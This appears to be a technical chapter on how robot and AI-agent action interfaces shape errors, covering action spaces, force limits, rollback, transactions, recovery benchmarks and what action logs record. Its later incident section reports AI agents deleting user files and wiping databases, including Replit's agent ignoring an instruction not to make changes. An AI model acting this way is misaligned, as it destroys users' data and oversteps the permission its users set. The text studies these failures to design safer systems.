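For programs with both an API and a screen, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends structured calls where they are adequate and screen control where they aren't, with the same rules applied to both. If the rules applied only to structured calls, an agent whose refund of 5,000 had just failed the 500 limit on `amount` could open the billing page and enter it there.

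## How a robot's action space changes its errors

A robot arm acts on an object by moving to it, and its commands specify only the movement. "Move the hand 5 mm forward," for example, refers to a position and doesn't include any information about the cup or door handle that should be there. Roboticists call the set of commands an arm accepts its action space. The choice of action space affects how far the arm misses its target and how hard it presses on whatever it touches.

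### What a movement command specifies

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. A trained model called a policy takes in camera images and sends a new command perhaps 25 times a second. The command can specify the angles of the joints or the position and orientation of the hand. Either can be given as an absolute target, an increment or a velocity.

| Command | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
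| Absolute joint angles | Elbow to 70° | Turns each joint towards its target |
| Joint increments | Elbow 2° further | Adds the increment to a starting angle, then turns the joint towards the sum |
| Joint velocities | Elbow at 10° per second | Brings each joint to the requested speed |
| Absolute hand pose | Hand to 40 cm forward, 5 cm up | Calculates joint angles that put the hand there, then turns the joints towards them |
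| Hand increments | Hand 5 mm forward | Adds the increment to a starting pose, then calculates joint angles |
| Hand velocity | Hand forward at 5 cm per second | Calculates joint speeds that move the hand that way |

A robot arm makes different errors depending on whether the agent commands its joint angles or its hand pose. If the shoulder angle is wrong by 1° and the hand is 60 cm from the shoulder, the hand misses by about 10 mm. The same error in a wrist joint 10 cm from the fingertips moves them by less than 2 mm. Commanding the hand pose avoids this magnification, but the joint angles must then be calculated from the pose, which is called inverse kinematics. This calculation becomes unreliable near poses such as a fully straight elbow, where a small movement of the hand can require a very large movement of the joints.

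A low-level controller then sets the motor torques. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, give its two basic rules. If a joint is at angle q and moving at speed v, and the command asks for angle q′ or speed v′, then

torque = Kₚ(q′ − q) − Kᵥv for a position command, and

torque = Kᵥ(v′ − v) for a velocity command.

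The position rule works like a spring of stiffness Kₚ that pulls the joint towards its target, with a damper of strength Kᵥ that resists motion. The controller never compares the target with the cup's position, so if the target is 3 cm to the left of the cup, the spring pulls the arm there just as hard.

Many policies plan several commands at a time, in a group called a chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy takes in a new image and plans the next one. Until then, the policy can't respond to anything that happens, so the robot has time to drift.

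### Increments beat absolute targets in most tests

*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices in over 13,000 attempts on real robots, using more than 500 trained models. The models learned by imitating demonstrations, with 250 per task in the main experiments on real arms. The single-arm tasks were touching a cube, picking up a cup, and putting a cup on a plate. The two-arm task was transferring a cube into a bowl. Ten more tasks were in simulation.

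Each task had two kinds of policy. A regression policy predicts a single chunk that tends towards the average of the demonstrations. A flow-matching policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk, so it can represent several ways of doing a task. The figures for real robots are progress scores out of 100, which include partial credit for steps such as touching the cup without lifting it. The figures for simulation are success rates.

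| Setting and policy | Hand, absolute | Hand, increments | Joints, absolute | Joints, increments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm, regression | 69.0 | 89.6 | 77.3 | 88.0 |
| One arm, flow matching | 74.0 | 91.4 | 85.0 | 95.9 |
| One arm, one model for all tasks, regression | 69.8 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 85.8 |
| One arm, one model for all tasks, flow matching | 87.5 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Two arms, regression | 63.7 | 67.0 | 51.6 | 69.6 |
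| Two arms, flow matching | 64.6 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| Simulation, regression | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 46.3 |
| Simulation, flow matching | 26.0 | 37.0 | 32.3 | 48.0 |

Increments did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other. Feng and colleagues think increments are easier to learn. When the hand is 5 cm from a cup, the last movement towards it is much the same wherever the cup stands on the table, but the absolute coordinates change with the cup's position. To produce those coordinates, the policy has to work out from the image where everything is relative to the robot's base.

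The paper describes the advantage of increments as consistent, but it was weaker on the two-arm task. After the number of demonstrations doubled to 500, absolute targets scored 1 to 7 points higher than increments on that task in three of four comparisons. More data may let a policy learn the geometry that absolute targets require, although increments kept a clear lead on average across the four real tasks.

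Whether joint angles or hand poses worked better depended on the setting. With incremental commands on one arm, the regression policy did about equally well with either, while the flow-matching policy scored 4.5 points higher with joint angles. Hand poses compared more favorably when the policy learned from two kinds of arm at once or started from a large model already trained on other robots. This is probably because "5 mm forward" describes the same movement on any arm, while the movement produced by turning the elbow 2° depends on the arm.

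*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated kitchen tasks. Absolute hand targets had the lowest success rate for all four kinds of policy tested, 2 to 21 percentage points below targets measured from the hand's pose at the start of the chunk. Success rates for joint and hand commands differed by at most one percentage point.

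Increments don't always perform better. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trained policies for many-jointed robot hands under two established training set-ups. Joint increments performed about as well as absolute angles in one and much worse in the other. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to hands like these or to fast tasks such as table tennis.

### How errors add up along a chunk

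Within a chunk, an increment can be measured from the position the previous step aimed for (a step-by-step increment) or from where the robot was when the chunk began (an offset from the start). If each step aims 10 mm further in the same direction, successive offsets from the start are 10, 20 and 30 mm.

Let s be the hand's position at the start of a chunk, zⱼ the movement the policy predicts for step j, and eⱼ the error in that prediction. With step-by-step increments, the target at step k is

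s + z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ, so its error is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

With offsets from the start, the target at step k is

s + zₖ, so its error is only eₖ.

Suppose the hand should move 100 mm forward in ten equal steps, and every prediction is 2 mm too long. If the model predicts step-by-step increments, each is 12 mm, so the hand ends at 120 mm, 20 mm too far. If it predicts offsets from the starting position, they are 12, 22, 32 and so on up to 102 mm, so the hand ends only 2 mm too far.

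Feng and colleagues prove a general limit on this growth. They measure a chunk's error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors at each step. For step-by-step increments over a chunk of k steps, the error in the targets can be as much as about (2k + 1)/π times the error in the predictions. For offsets from the start, the factor is 1 at any chunk length.

With ten steps, (2k + 1)/π is about 6.7. The ten prediction errors of 2 mm combine to √(10 × 2²), or 6.3 mm, so the combined target error can be at most about 42 mm. The target errors are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 mm, which combine to 39 mm, so a constant bias is close to the worst case. If the prediction errors were independent and random, with a typical size of 2 mm, they would partly cancel, and the final position would typically be off by about 6 mm instead of 20.

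On the real arm, offsets from the start did better on all three tasks, by roughly 10% on average, so Feng and colleagues used them for all the increments in the table above. Yi and colleagues found a much smaller difference in simulation. With chunks of 24 steps, offsets from the start scored about 2 points higher for three kinds of policy and 1 point lower for the fourth. The difference may be smaller partly because their step-by-step version measured each increment from the pose the arm had actually reached, although prediction errors still accumulate with that method.

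The proof compares prediction errors of equal size, but as Feng and colleagues point out, a distant offset is usually harder to predict than the next small step. The real advantage of offsets could therefore be smaller than the comparison of 20 mm with 2 mm suggests. The proof also gives absolute targets the same factor of 1 as offsets from the start, so it can't explain why increments beat absolute targets. The explanation must lie in learning or feedback.

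There is some evidence that feedback matters. Feng and colleagues trained every policy to predict two seconds of movement, then varied how much of that movement the robot carried out before taking a new image. Policies that predicted increments worked best when the robot carried out shorter stretches, while those that predicted absolute targets worked best with longer ones. In the main comparison, the increment policies used a new image every second and the absolute-target policies every two seconds. If someone moves the cup just after an image is taken, both kinds of policy continue towards its old position, but the increment policy can respond sooner.

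### Smoothness and collisions on a real arm

Success rates don't show how roughly an arm moves. Azimi and colleagues compared four action spaces on a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed research arm. The policies learned by trial and error in simulation, then controlled the real arm using images from a wrist camera. Each action space was tested in 12 attempts to pick up a small block and ten attempts to push the block around for 12 seconds. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so lower jerk means smoother motion. All the figures except the success rates are medians.

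| Command | Picks that succeeded | Jerk, picking (m/s³) | Distance pushed | Collisions, pushing | Jerk, pushing (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand increments | 42% | 26.9 | 0.05 m | 0 | 60.3 |
| Hand velocity | 0% | 24.6 | 0.00 m | 2.5 | 24.9 |
| Joint increments | 100% | 52.6 | 0.10 m | 0 | 24.4 |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 16.0 | 0.41 m | 8.0 | 14.3 |

Joint velocity commands gave the smoothest motion in both tasks and tied for the best picking success. Joint increments picked up the block in 2.1 seconds, compared with 3.6 for joint velocity, but only after careful tuning of the controller. Azimi and colleagues suggest that velocity commands are smoother because the arm's position depends on speed added up over time, so brief flickers in the policy's output have less effect on it. When the output is a position target, each flicker immediately changes the pull of the spring.

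In simulation, the arm picked up the block in at least 98% of attempts with each of the four action spaces, so a simulated test would not have revealed the problems with the two hand-based ones. With hand increments, the real arm often dragged the block towards its own base before lifting. With hand velocity, it drifted into unstable positions or left the permitted area. Azimi and colleagues attribute these failures to inverse kinematics, because any difference between the simulated arm's dimensions and the real one's produces wrong joint targets. Feng and colleagues had good results with hand increments, but most of their policies learned from demonstrations on the same kind of arm they later controlled.

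Joint velocity, the smoothest action space, also had the most collisions in the pushing task, mainly because the gripper struck the edges of the block. Policies using joint velocity pushed the block about four times as far as those using joint increments, so they had more opportunity to collide. Still, Azimi and colleagues judged that contact was gentler with the position-based commands. They attribute this to their having reduced the controller's stiffness, not to the policies' skill at avoiding contact. They counted collisions but don't report contact forces, so their benchmark doesn't show how much gentler the contact was.

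### Controllers that yield

In 1985, Hogan described impedance control, which lets a robot arm give way on contact. The controller uses a chosen stiffness and damping to set how strongly the arm resists being pushed away from its target, instead of forcing it to an exact position. The position rule given earlier is a simple version of impedance control.

Suppose a policy's estimate of a table's height is wrong, so it sets a target 5 cm below the surface. If the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the hand presses on the table with 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg. At 200 newtons per metre, it presses with 10 newtons. But the softer spring holds its position less well. A load of 2 newtons that the controller doesn't account for makes the hand sag by 10 mm instead of 2 mm.

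Azimi and colleagues describe two 2019 studies that brought this idea into robot learning. In simulation, Martín-Martín and colleagues had policies control the robot's hand through an impedance controller while following a path, opening doors and wiping surfaces. This method compared well with commanding joint torque, velocity or position. Varin and colleagues found that a similar method performed consistently well in simulated hammering, pushing and fitting a peg into a hole.

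*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) adds force measurements from real robot arms. An experienced operator steered the robot through each of four tasks 30 times with a stiff position controller and 30 times with a yielding one. The peak forces come from representative attempts, so they are not averages.

| Task | Success, stiff | Success, yielding | Peak force, stiff | Peak force, yielding |
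|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 11 N | 12 N |
| Opening a door | 83% | 100% | 121 N | 35 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 80% | 100% | 94 N | 29 N |
| Carrying a box with two hands (left, right) | 87% | 100% | 73 N, 85 N | 33 N, 26 N |

A door handle can move only along an arc. If the commanded path strays from the arc by a centimetre, a stiff controller pulls against the hinge, while a yielding one lets the hand follow the door. Stacking blocks imposes no such constraint, and the choice of controller made little difference in that task. Of the about 207,000 hours of robot recordings in the study, 18.5% involved tasks that clearly needed a yielding controller.

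Low stiffness also reduces the effect of a policy's own errors. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained policies by imitation with many combinations of stiffness and damping, while keeping the demonstrated motion almost the same. Low stiffness with strong damping gave the best results on all six tasks, even though those policies matched the demonstrated commands less closely. When the team added random errors to a fixed series of commands, the low-stiffness settings kept the arm near its path, while the stiffest ones made it fail completely.

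But Bronars and colleagues also warn that a soft controller does not guarantee gentle behaviour. A policy that detects the arm giving way can place the next target further ahead, which makes the controller pull harder. The researchers trained one policy that held a pose firmly through a soft controller, and another that gave way smoothly through a stiff one. To limit contact force reliably, a robot needs a cap on the force itself as well as a soft controller.

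Damping can also cause trouble. Policies transferred from simulation to a real arm did worst with high stiffness and strong damping, where the arm tended to vibrate. Across all the settings, reducing the command rate from 100 a second to ten cut the share of attempts that ended in vibration from 21.8% to 5.0%.

### When the arm doesn't do what the command asked

A robot command can be correct and still have the wrong effect, because real joints have friction, gears have slack and loads make an arm sag. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, measured this in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The mismatch between commanded and actual motion averaged 32.9% on their scale for a new arm and 35.0% for an arm of the same type after a year of use, so wear explains little of it.

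They also tested a model called π₀.₅ on an arm with specific simulated faults. It succeeded in 97% of attempts with no added faults, 44% with a heavy payload, and 30% when all the joints were badly worn. Each fault was more complicated than random noise. With slack gears, for example, the motor turns a little before the arm moves, but only when the joint reverses direction. The same command can therefore have different effects depending on the previous one.

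The same command can also move two robots of the same model differently. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) recorded a series of hand increments on one Franka arm and replayed it 50 times on that arm and on another. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the first arm and 32.6 mm on the second. They then trained a policy on the first arm to move a box from the floor to a desk, and changed one condition at a time.

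| Condition | Ordinary policy | With a correction learned on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Another arm of the same model | 18% | 84% |
| Box of 530 g instead of 90 g | 0% | 92% |
| Controller stiffness halved | 25% | 95% |
| Controller stiffness raised by half | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary policy succeeded in 98% of attempts under the original conditions. It gripped the heavier box but couldn't lift it. With the stiffer controller, the hand reached past the box every time. The movement produced by a 5 mm increment therefore also depends on the arm, the load and the controller's settings.

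The starting point of each increment can make this worse. Suppose a controller with a stiffness of 600 newtons per metre adds each 5 mm increment to the hand's measured position. The upward pull never exceeds 3 newtons, however many times the policy repeats the command. The extra 440 g in the heavier box weighs 4.3 newtons, so the hand could stay stuck indefinitely. If the controller instead adds each increment to the previous target, the pull grows until the box rises. But the force also grows if a table edge blocks the hand. After ten blocked steps, the target is 50 mm past the edge, and the hand presses on the edge with 30 newtons.

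Lee, Jeon and colleagues separate the desired motion from the command that produces it. Their policy predicts how far the hand should move, Δp, and a small linear formula calculates the command, u = WΔp + b. The robot fits W and b in about a minute of random movements, then adjusts them after every step by comparing its command with the resulting motion. When the hand lifted the heavy box, the upward component of b increased within the same attempt.

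Lee, Baek and colleagues instead adjust the policy while the robot works, so it learns to command more movement where the arm falls short. On two real arms, this raised average success over four tasks from about 40% to between 71% and 76%. In simulation with added faults, the gains were only 2.5 and 7.5 points. A cruder correction, which subtracted the average error of the last chunk from the next one, reduced success from 41.7% to 23.6%. Because the error changes with the arm's pose and direction, a correction for one movement can be wrong for the next.

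Both methods rely on the robot's own measurements of its position. If a joint's zero point is wrong by 2°, every reading and every absolute joint target is also wrong by 2°. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* explains that joint increments cancel this error because each is the difference between two angles with the same offset. But the policy still receives the wrong readings as input, and in the tests a miscalibrated robot failed all 30 attempts.

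### Limits on force, speed and workspace

Robots seldom reject a wrong command the way a text-editing tool rejects an edit when the text to be replaced isn't in the file. If a policy aims 3 cm to the left of the cup, the hand goes there and closes on air or on another object. A robot can detect a target its arm can't reach, but a wrong target on the same table is usually within reach.

Many robots therefore rely on limits. Azimi and colleagues stopped an attempt if the hand left a set area or after ten failed grasps. They also barred the hand from coming closer than 45 cm to the base in the direction of the robot, after hand increments kept dragging the block that way. In Bronars and colleagues' trials with human operators, the robot stopped with a fault if it exceeded a limit on position, speed or torque. These stops come closest to a clean failure because the robot stops and reports why,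 although it may already have moved something.

Other limits change the command without stopping the robot. In *GOTT* (2026), the software caps each hand increment at 8 mm along any axis and sends ten increments a second, so the hand's target can't move faster than 8 cm a second along that axis. It also trims any target beyond the arm's physical limits. If a policy could command a 20 mm move under such a cap, the hand would move 8 mm and the policy would get no error message. It would have to detect the shortfall from its next observation.

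Capping the size of each step doesn't cap the force, because the target position can keep moving away from the hand when something blocks the hand. To cap the force, the controller needs a limit on torque or on the distance between the hand and the target position. Like the 500 limit in the refund tool, these limits restrict how much harm a wrong action can do, but they don't prevent the agent from acting on the wrong thing, so a hand that moves slowly and gently can still pick up the wrong cup.

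Increments usually did better than absolute targets in the robot tests, even though the binding condition seems to favor absolute targets. If someone knocks the arm 20 mm sideways before a command runs, "5 mm forward" refers to a different point, while an absolute target still refers to the same one. Similarly, an edit that uses a line number lands in the wrong place if lines are added or removed above it. But increments are easier to learn, and the policy soon gets a new image that shows where the hand is, so the next chunk can correct a 20 mm error.

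An edit by line number isn't corrected this way, because the whole change takes effect at once and the agent may see only a success message. Feedback has limits on robots too, as the policy that couldn't lift the heavier box shows. Positional references work well when each action is small, the agent quickly sees its effect and the next action can make up for the error, so a general rule against them would be too broad. Even a robot can't make up for an error once it lets go of a glass, because no later movement can undo the fall.

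## Undoing a wrong action

Many wrong actions can be reversed, but only if someone notices the error, knows what the target was like before, and has a way to restore it. Action interfaces differ in how much they help with each of these.

| Action | Sign of an error | Record of the earlier state | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by line number | Often none | None in the command | A saved copy of the file |
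| Edit by quoted text | A failed match, if the quotation is wrong | The old text is in the command | Swap the old and new text |
| Click | The next screenshot, if the effect is visible | None in the command | The program's own undo, if it has one |
| Deletion from a shell | Often none | None in the command | A backup |
| Typed tool call | The tool's reply | Only if the tool returns the old value | A matching tool, such as a cancellation |
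| Robot movement | The next camera image | The arm's starting pose | Moving back, unless something broke |

A search-and-replace edit contains almost everything needed to undo it. If an agent replaced thirteen lines of `reports.py` with four, the harness can search for the four and put the thirteen back. GNU patch can apply a unified diff in reverse in much the same way. The harness can undo a line-range edit only if it saved the deleted lines itself.

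### Reversing a single action

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action *a* reversible if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. If an agent changes a timeout from 30 to 60, the inverse is to set it back to 30, which requires a record of the original value.

The undo command in most programs reverses the latest change, even if the mistake came earlier. If an agent types a wrong amount into a spreadsheet and then corrects a date in another cell, pressing Ctrl+Z once restores the wrong date and leaves the wrong amount in place.

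Some actions have no exact inverse but have a compensating action, such as a refund for a charge. In the Saga pattern, which database researchers described in 1987, each step of a long job has a compensating step, and if the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system has a language model write the compensating steps in advance, while the STRATUS system keeps a stack of executed actions for an undo agent to reverse. *POLAR* objects that a reviewer can check such a rollback only after it has run.

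A compensating action rarely restores everything. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and an apology doesn't remove the mistaken email from anyone's inbox. The compensating action can also be applied to the wrong account. If an agent charges customer 4128 instead of 4182 and then refunds 4182, both accounts are wrong.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot saves the earlier state, so nobody has to work out an inverse for each action. Version-control programs such as Git do this for files, and SWE-agent and OpenHands use Git to reset code. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that resetting files does not reset running programs. Suppose an agent changes a setting in a file, starts a test server that reads it, and then resets the file. The file has the old setting again, but the server is still using the new one.

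In *DeltaBox*'s comparison of snapshots, a file-system snapshot saves only files and takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a snapshot of a small virtual machine saves only running programs and takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds. If the harness took a snapshot before each of 50 actions, the total delay would be at most 5 seconds with file-system snapshots and at most 100 seconds with virtual-machine snapshots.

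*Planarian* (2026) combines a file-system snapshot with a checkpoint of every running process. The checkpointing program it uses can normally save just the changes since the last checkpoint, but the first checkpoint after a restore has to be complete. An agent that often goes back and tries something else would therefore need many full copies. *Planarian* avoids them by altering the recorded creation time of the earlier checkpoint.

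In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can call a rollback tool and give a reason. The harness then returns it to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. Without the note, the agent might repeat the mistake, because the restored state would have no record of it.

A snapshot covers only the machine or files it was taken from. Restoring a server doesn't recall the emails sent from it, and if the agent then repeats its work, it may send them again.

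### Holding effects back until the end

A transaction groups several actions so that they become permanent together or not at all. Making them permanent is called committing. Databases have long used transactions, and several systems from 2026 extend them to agents' tools.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email.

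1. It makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee.
2. It holds the email back and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
3. If every step succeeds and no earlier work on the same bookings is pending, it sends the email and treats the reservations as final.
4. If a step fails, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

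They tested this with a task that the system had to abandon before its email should have gone out. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for abandoning it, such as a tool failure or a timeout.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong category | 300 |
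| Atomix | 0 |

Compensation failed because an email cannot be unsent. Restoring a checkpoint failed after tool errors and timeouts because the retry sent the message again. The exact rates depend on the mix of reasons, since compensation let emails through for four of the five. Like Atomix, two older techniques sent no emails by mistake, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

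Atomix has a smaller advantage on tasks where the main problem is a failing tool. Mohammadi and colleagues ran an agent on 30 customer-service tasks and gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, and checkpoint replay finished 53%, a difference of one task. Six other arrangements, including compensation alone, finished 0 to 7%.

Transactions also have limits. The hotel sees a reservation before the agent has committed to it. If a transaction ends with two payments, the system has to release them one after the other, so the first can succeed and the second fail. Atomix protects only calls that pass through it, so an agent with an unrestricted shell could send an email directly. An agent that needs the customer's reply to continue has to send the email before the transaction commits.

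*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies transactions to a whole task. The agent changes a shadow copy of the files, while messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Cordon commits only if the complete set of changes passes its rules, the outward actions are still waiting, and the local changes are still reversible. Checking the whole set can reveal problems that no single step would. In one example, an agent could expose a secret key through a series of individually normal steps: it reads logs containing the key, summarises them, and prepares to post the summary in a company chat.

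Chen's team tested 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. Ordinary execution let all 45 through, checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's median rollback time was about 4 milliseconds. The workflows contained the kinds of violations Cordon checks for, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle an agent that breaks no rule but emails the wrong customer.

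### Previews and confirmation

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. In the earlier example of deleting old logs, replacing `-delete` with `-print` makes `find` list the files. If the agent has left `/logs` off the path, customers' uploads appear in the list. The files could still change before the real command runs, so it is safer to save the list, check it, and delete only the files on it.

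Many tools have no such mode. ToolEmu, one of the systems *POLAR* reviews, emulates tool calls in a sandbox before anyone deploys the agent. This can reveal mistakes the agent tends to make, but a simulated customer database can't show that number 4128 belongs to the wrong person in the real one.

Confirmation requires a person to approve a command before it takes effect. This takes the person's attention and delays the agent, and someone who gets fifty requests a day may start approving them unread. It therefore makes sense to require confirmation mainly for steps that the harness can't reverse, such as payments and emails.

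### Errors that trigger no rollback

Automatic rollback needs a trigger. Atomix rolls back when a tool fails, the information behind a plan becomes outdated, or a check rejects the result. If an agent books a hotel in the wrong city and the booking succeeds, none of these happens, so the transaction commits and the confirmation goes out. Atomix lets developers add their own check before the commit, and *Agentic Transaction* (2026) allows a commit only if the work meets the task's conditions. Either method would catch this error only if someone had thought to include the hotel's city in the conditions.

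Tests can trigger an undo, but only for errors they cover. The signed-in test in the `reports.py` example didn't detect that the login check was gone. A test that tried to delete a report without signing in would have failed, and the harness could then have restored the file. Althoubi adds that a reviewing model may miss a subtle error and that a person can't check every action of a fast agent.

A harness can catch errors that nobody foresaw by comparing the state before and after an action. It saves a copy of the file, applies the edit, and lists the differences. If the agent said it would change only the body of `delete_report`, but the edit also removed the `@require_login` line, the list will include a change the agent didn't announce. The harness can then undo the edit or ask the agent to explain. In the `client.py` example, the comparison would show a change in `upload` when the agent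 had named `fetch`.

This works only if the agent states its target separately from the command and, as with quoted button labels, has chosen the right target. The harness also has to select what to compare. A difference in one file is easy to read, but on a busy server the comparison would include changes by everyone else working at the time.

### How often agents recover

When nothing triggers a rollback, the agent has to notice its own mistake and work out how to fix it. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, a test of this ability. Experts marked the step where each of about 1,500 failed runs on desktop tasks went wrong, which yielded 1,216 cases covering 11 types of error. Each case replays a run through the mistake, and sometimes a few steps past it, before the agent being tested takes over. "Noticed" is the share of cases in which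 a language model judged from the agent's output that the agent had recognised the error immediately.

| Agent | Noticed | Finished, 1 step after the error | Finished, 5 steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B to locate targets | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% |
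| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

Every agent did worse when it took over later. By then the screen was further from the correct state, and the history contained more steps based on the mistake. Errors in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than low-level errors such as a misplaced click.

GPT-5.1 noticed errors about as often with Jedi, a small model that finds targets on the screen, as without it, but it finished more than twice as many tasks with Jedi. Bu and colleagues take this as evidence that Jedi helps the agent recover from the errors it notices. But Jedi may simply improve clicking in general, since success rates fell by about a third between one step and five both with and without it. An agent that can't click accurately will also have trouble clicking "Undo".

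The team trained RoTS-32B partly on examples of agents recovering from their own errors. More such training wasn't always better, since an agent that keeps doubting correct steps wastes its budget. In an experiment with a smaller model, success on ordinary desktop tasks peaked at 21.4% when a tenth of the examples involved reflection. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no such examples.

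GUI-RobustEval probably understates how often agents recover in normal use, because every case comes from a run in which an agent had failed. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MatToolBench*, looked at complete runs in materials-science software. About 30% of the screen-control runs they inspected had at least one grounding error. The agent corrected itself in half of those, leaving roughly 15% of runs in which it never recovered. They inspected runs from only one model, Doubao-seed-1-8.

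In one failed run, the agent was trying to arrange two spectra for comparison but kept clicking the wrong one of several similar toolbar icons. Each click opened another data grid, and by step 40 it had 19. None of these clicks destroyed anything, but the agent ran out of steps.

All these agents are older than the best current ones. They also worked on test machines, where a failed recovery cost nobody any data.

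### Three cases of lost data

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move the contents of a folder into a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what happened, drawing on Gupta's own analysis. The agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist instead renames the file to the name intended for the folder. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, until only the last was left.

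The agent could have prevented the loss by checking that the folder existed. But the interface made the mistake much more harmful, because the move command put files inside the destination folder only if it existed, and otherwise treated the destination as a single file. On Linux, `mv -t` accepts only an existing folder as the destination, so the same mistake would have failed without moving any files.

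When Gupta asked the agent to undo the moves, it looked for files in a folder that had never existed. In *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks*, Osmani recommends using the program's checkpoints and `/restore` command to undo changes. A checkpoint could have saved Gupta's files only if it had been made before the first move and had included them.

The second case is closer to a pure interface fault. *Incident Report*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, includes the agent's own account of trying to delete one build folder. The agent was working in PowerShell, a Windows shell, and passed the deletion to an older shell, `cmd`. The quotation marks around the path were not passed on correctly, so the deletion started from the root of the drive. It destroyed most of the user's desktop and project. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and it also damaged the project's Git history, which was in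 the same folder and could have been used to restore the project.

In a reply, someone who seems to be on Cursor's staff called this a known class of Windows issue and recommended turning on confirmation for commands. Confirmation might not have helped here, because the command still contained the correct path, so even a careful reader could have approved it. A dry run after the quotation marks had broken would have shown the real target. The agent also had permission to delete far more than the build folder, and Windows protected most system folders only because the agent's account couldn't delete them.

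The Replit case, also from July 2025, had more to do with decisions and permissions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. Hackaday (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to make further changes without permission, but it ran a database command that wiped the data. The cause was an ignored instruction, not a reference that had drifted or been badly quoted, and because the agent had access to the live database, nothing else stopped it. Replit's chief executive said this "should never be possible", according to WinBuzzer.

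Hackaday reported that Replit had no way to roll back the loss, but WinBuzzer reported that Lemkin eventually recovered his data. Someone who wrongly believes recovery is impossible may stop trying, or may overwrite what is left while rebuilding.

### Whether easy undo makes people careless

People may check an agent less if they think they can undo anything it does. Suppose undo reverses 90% of the damage from wrong file edits. The agent could then make up to ten times as many of those errors before the owner lost more than they would have without undo. But undo reverses none of the damage from emails sent to the wrong person, so if the owner also stops checking emails, each additional mistake does its full damage.

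In a case of careless delegation reported by Fortune (2026), a user named Grigorev let an agent plan and carry out a cleanup of duplicate resources. A setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real, and it erased the live system. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. He recovered the data only with help from Amazon's support staff, so easy recovery probably doesn't explain why he trusted the agent.

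One case isn't enough to show how people behave when undo really is easy. A harness can limit the risk by setting confirmation separately for different types of action, so that an owner who turns it off for file edits still has to approve payments, emails and the deletion of backups.

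## What the record of an action tells a reviewer

Suppose an agent pays a supplier, Northwind, 480 euros for invoice 2093. A month later, someone asks a reviewer whether the payment was right. What the harness's log contains depends on how the agent paid. Each entry below records the same payment made in a different way.

```
Coordinate click   14:02:11  click(640, 252)
Element click      14:02:11  click [13] button "Pay now"
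Script             14:02:11  for inv in unpaid("Northwind"):
                                 if inv.due <= today(): pay(inv)
Typed call         14:02:11  approve_payment(invoice=2093, amount=480)
```

| The reviewer needs | Coordinate click | Element click | Script | Typed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended target | Missing | A "Pay now" button, for an unknown invoice | A rule for choosing invoices | Invoice 2093 |
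| Actual target | Needs the screen at that moment | Needs the page at that moment | Needs the list of unpaid invoices at that moment | Invoice 2093, if the tool works as described |
| Values | On the screen | On the page | In the invoice records | 480 |
| Earlier state | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Authority | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Even the typed call, the most informative of the four entries, doesn't show whether someone had already paid the invoice or whether the user was allowed to spend 480 euros. A harness can add the user's name and the original request to any of the entries. The invoice's previous status is easiest to add to the typed call, because the tool can return "unpaid" along with the new status.

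### Working out afterwards what happened

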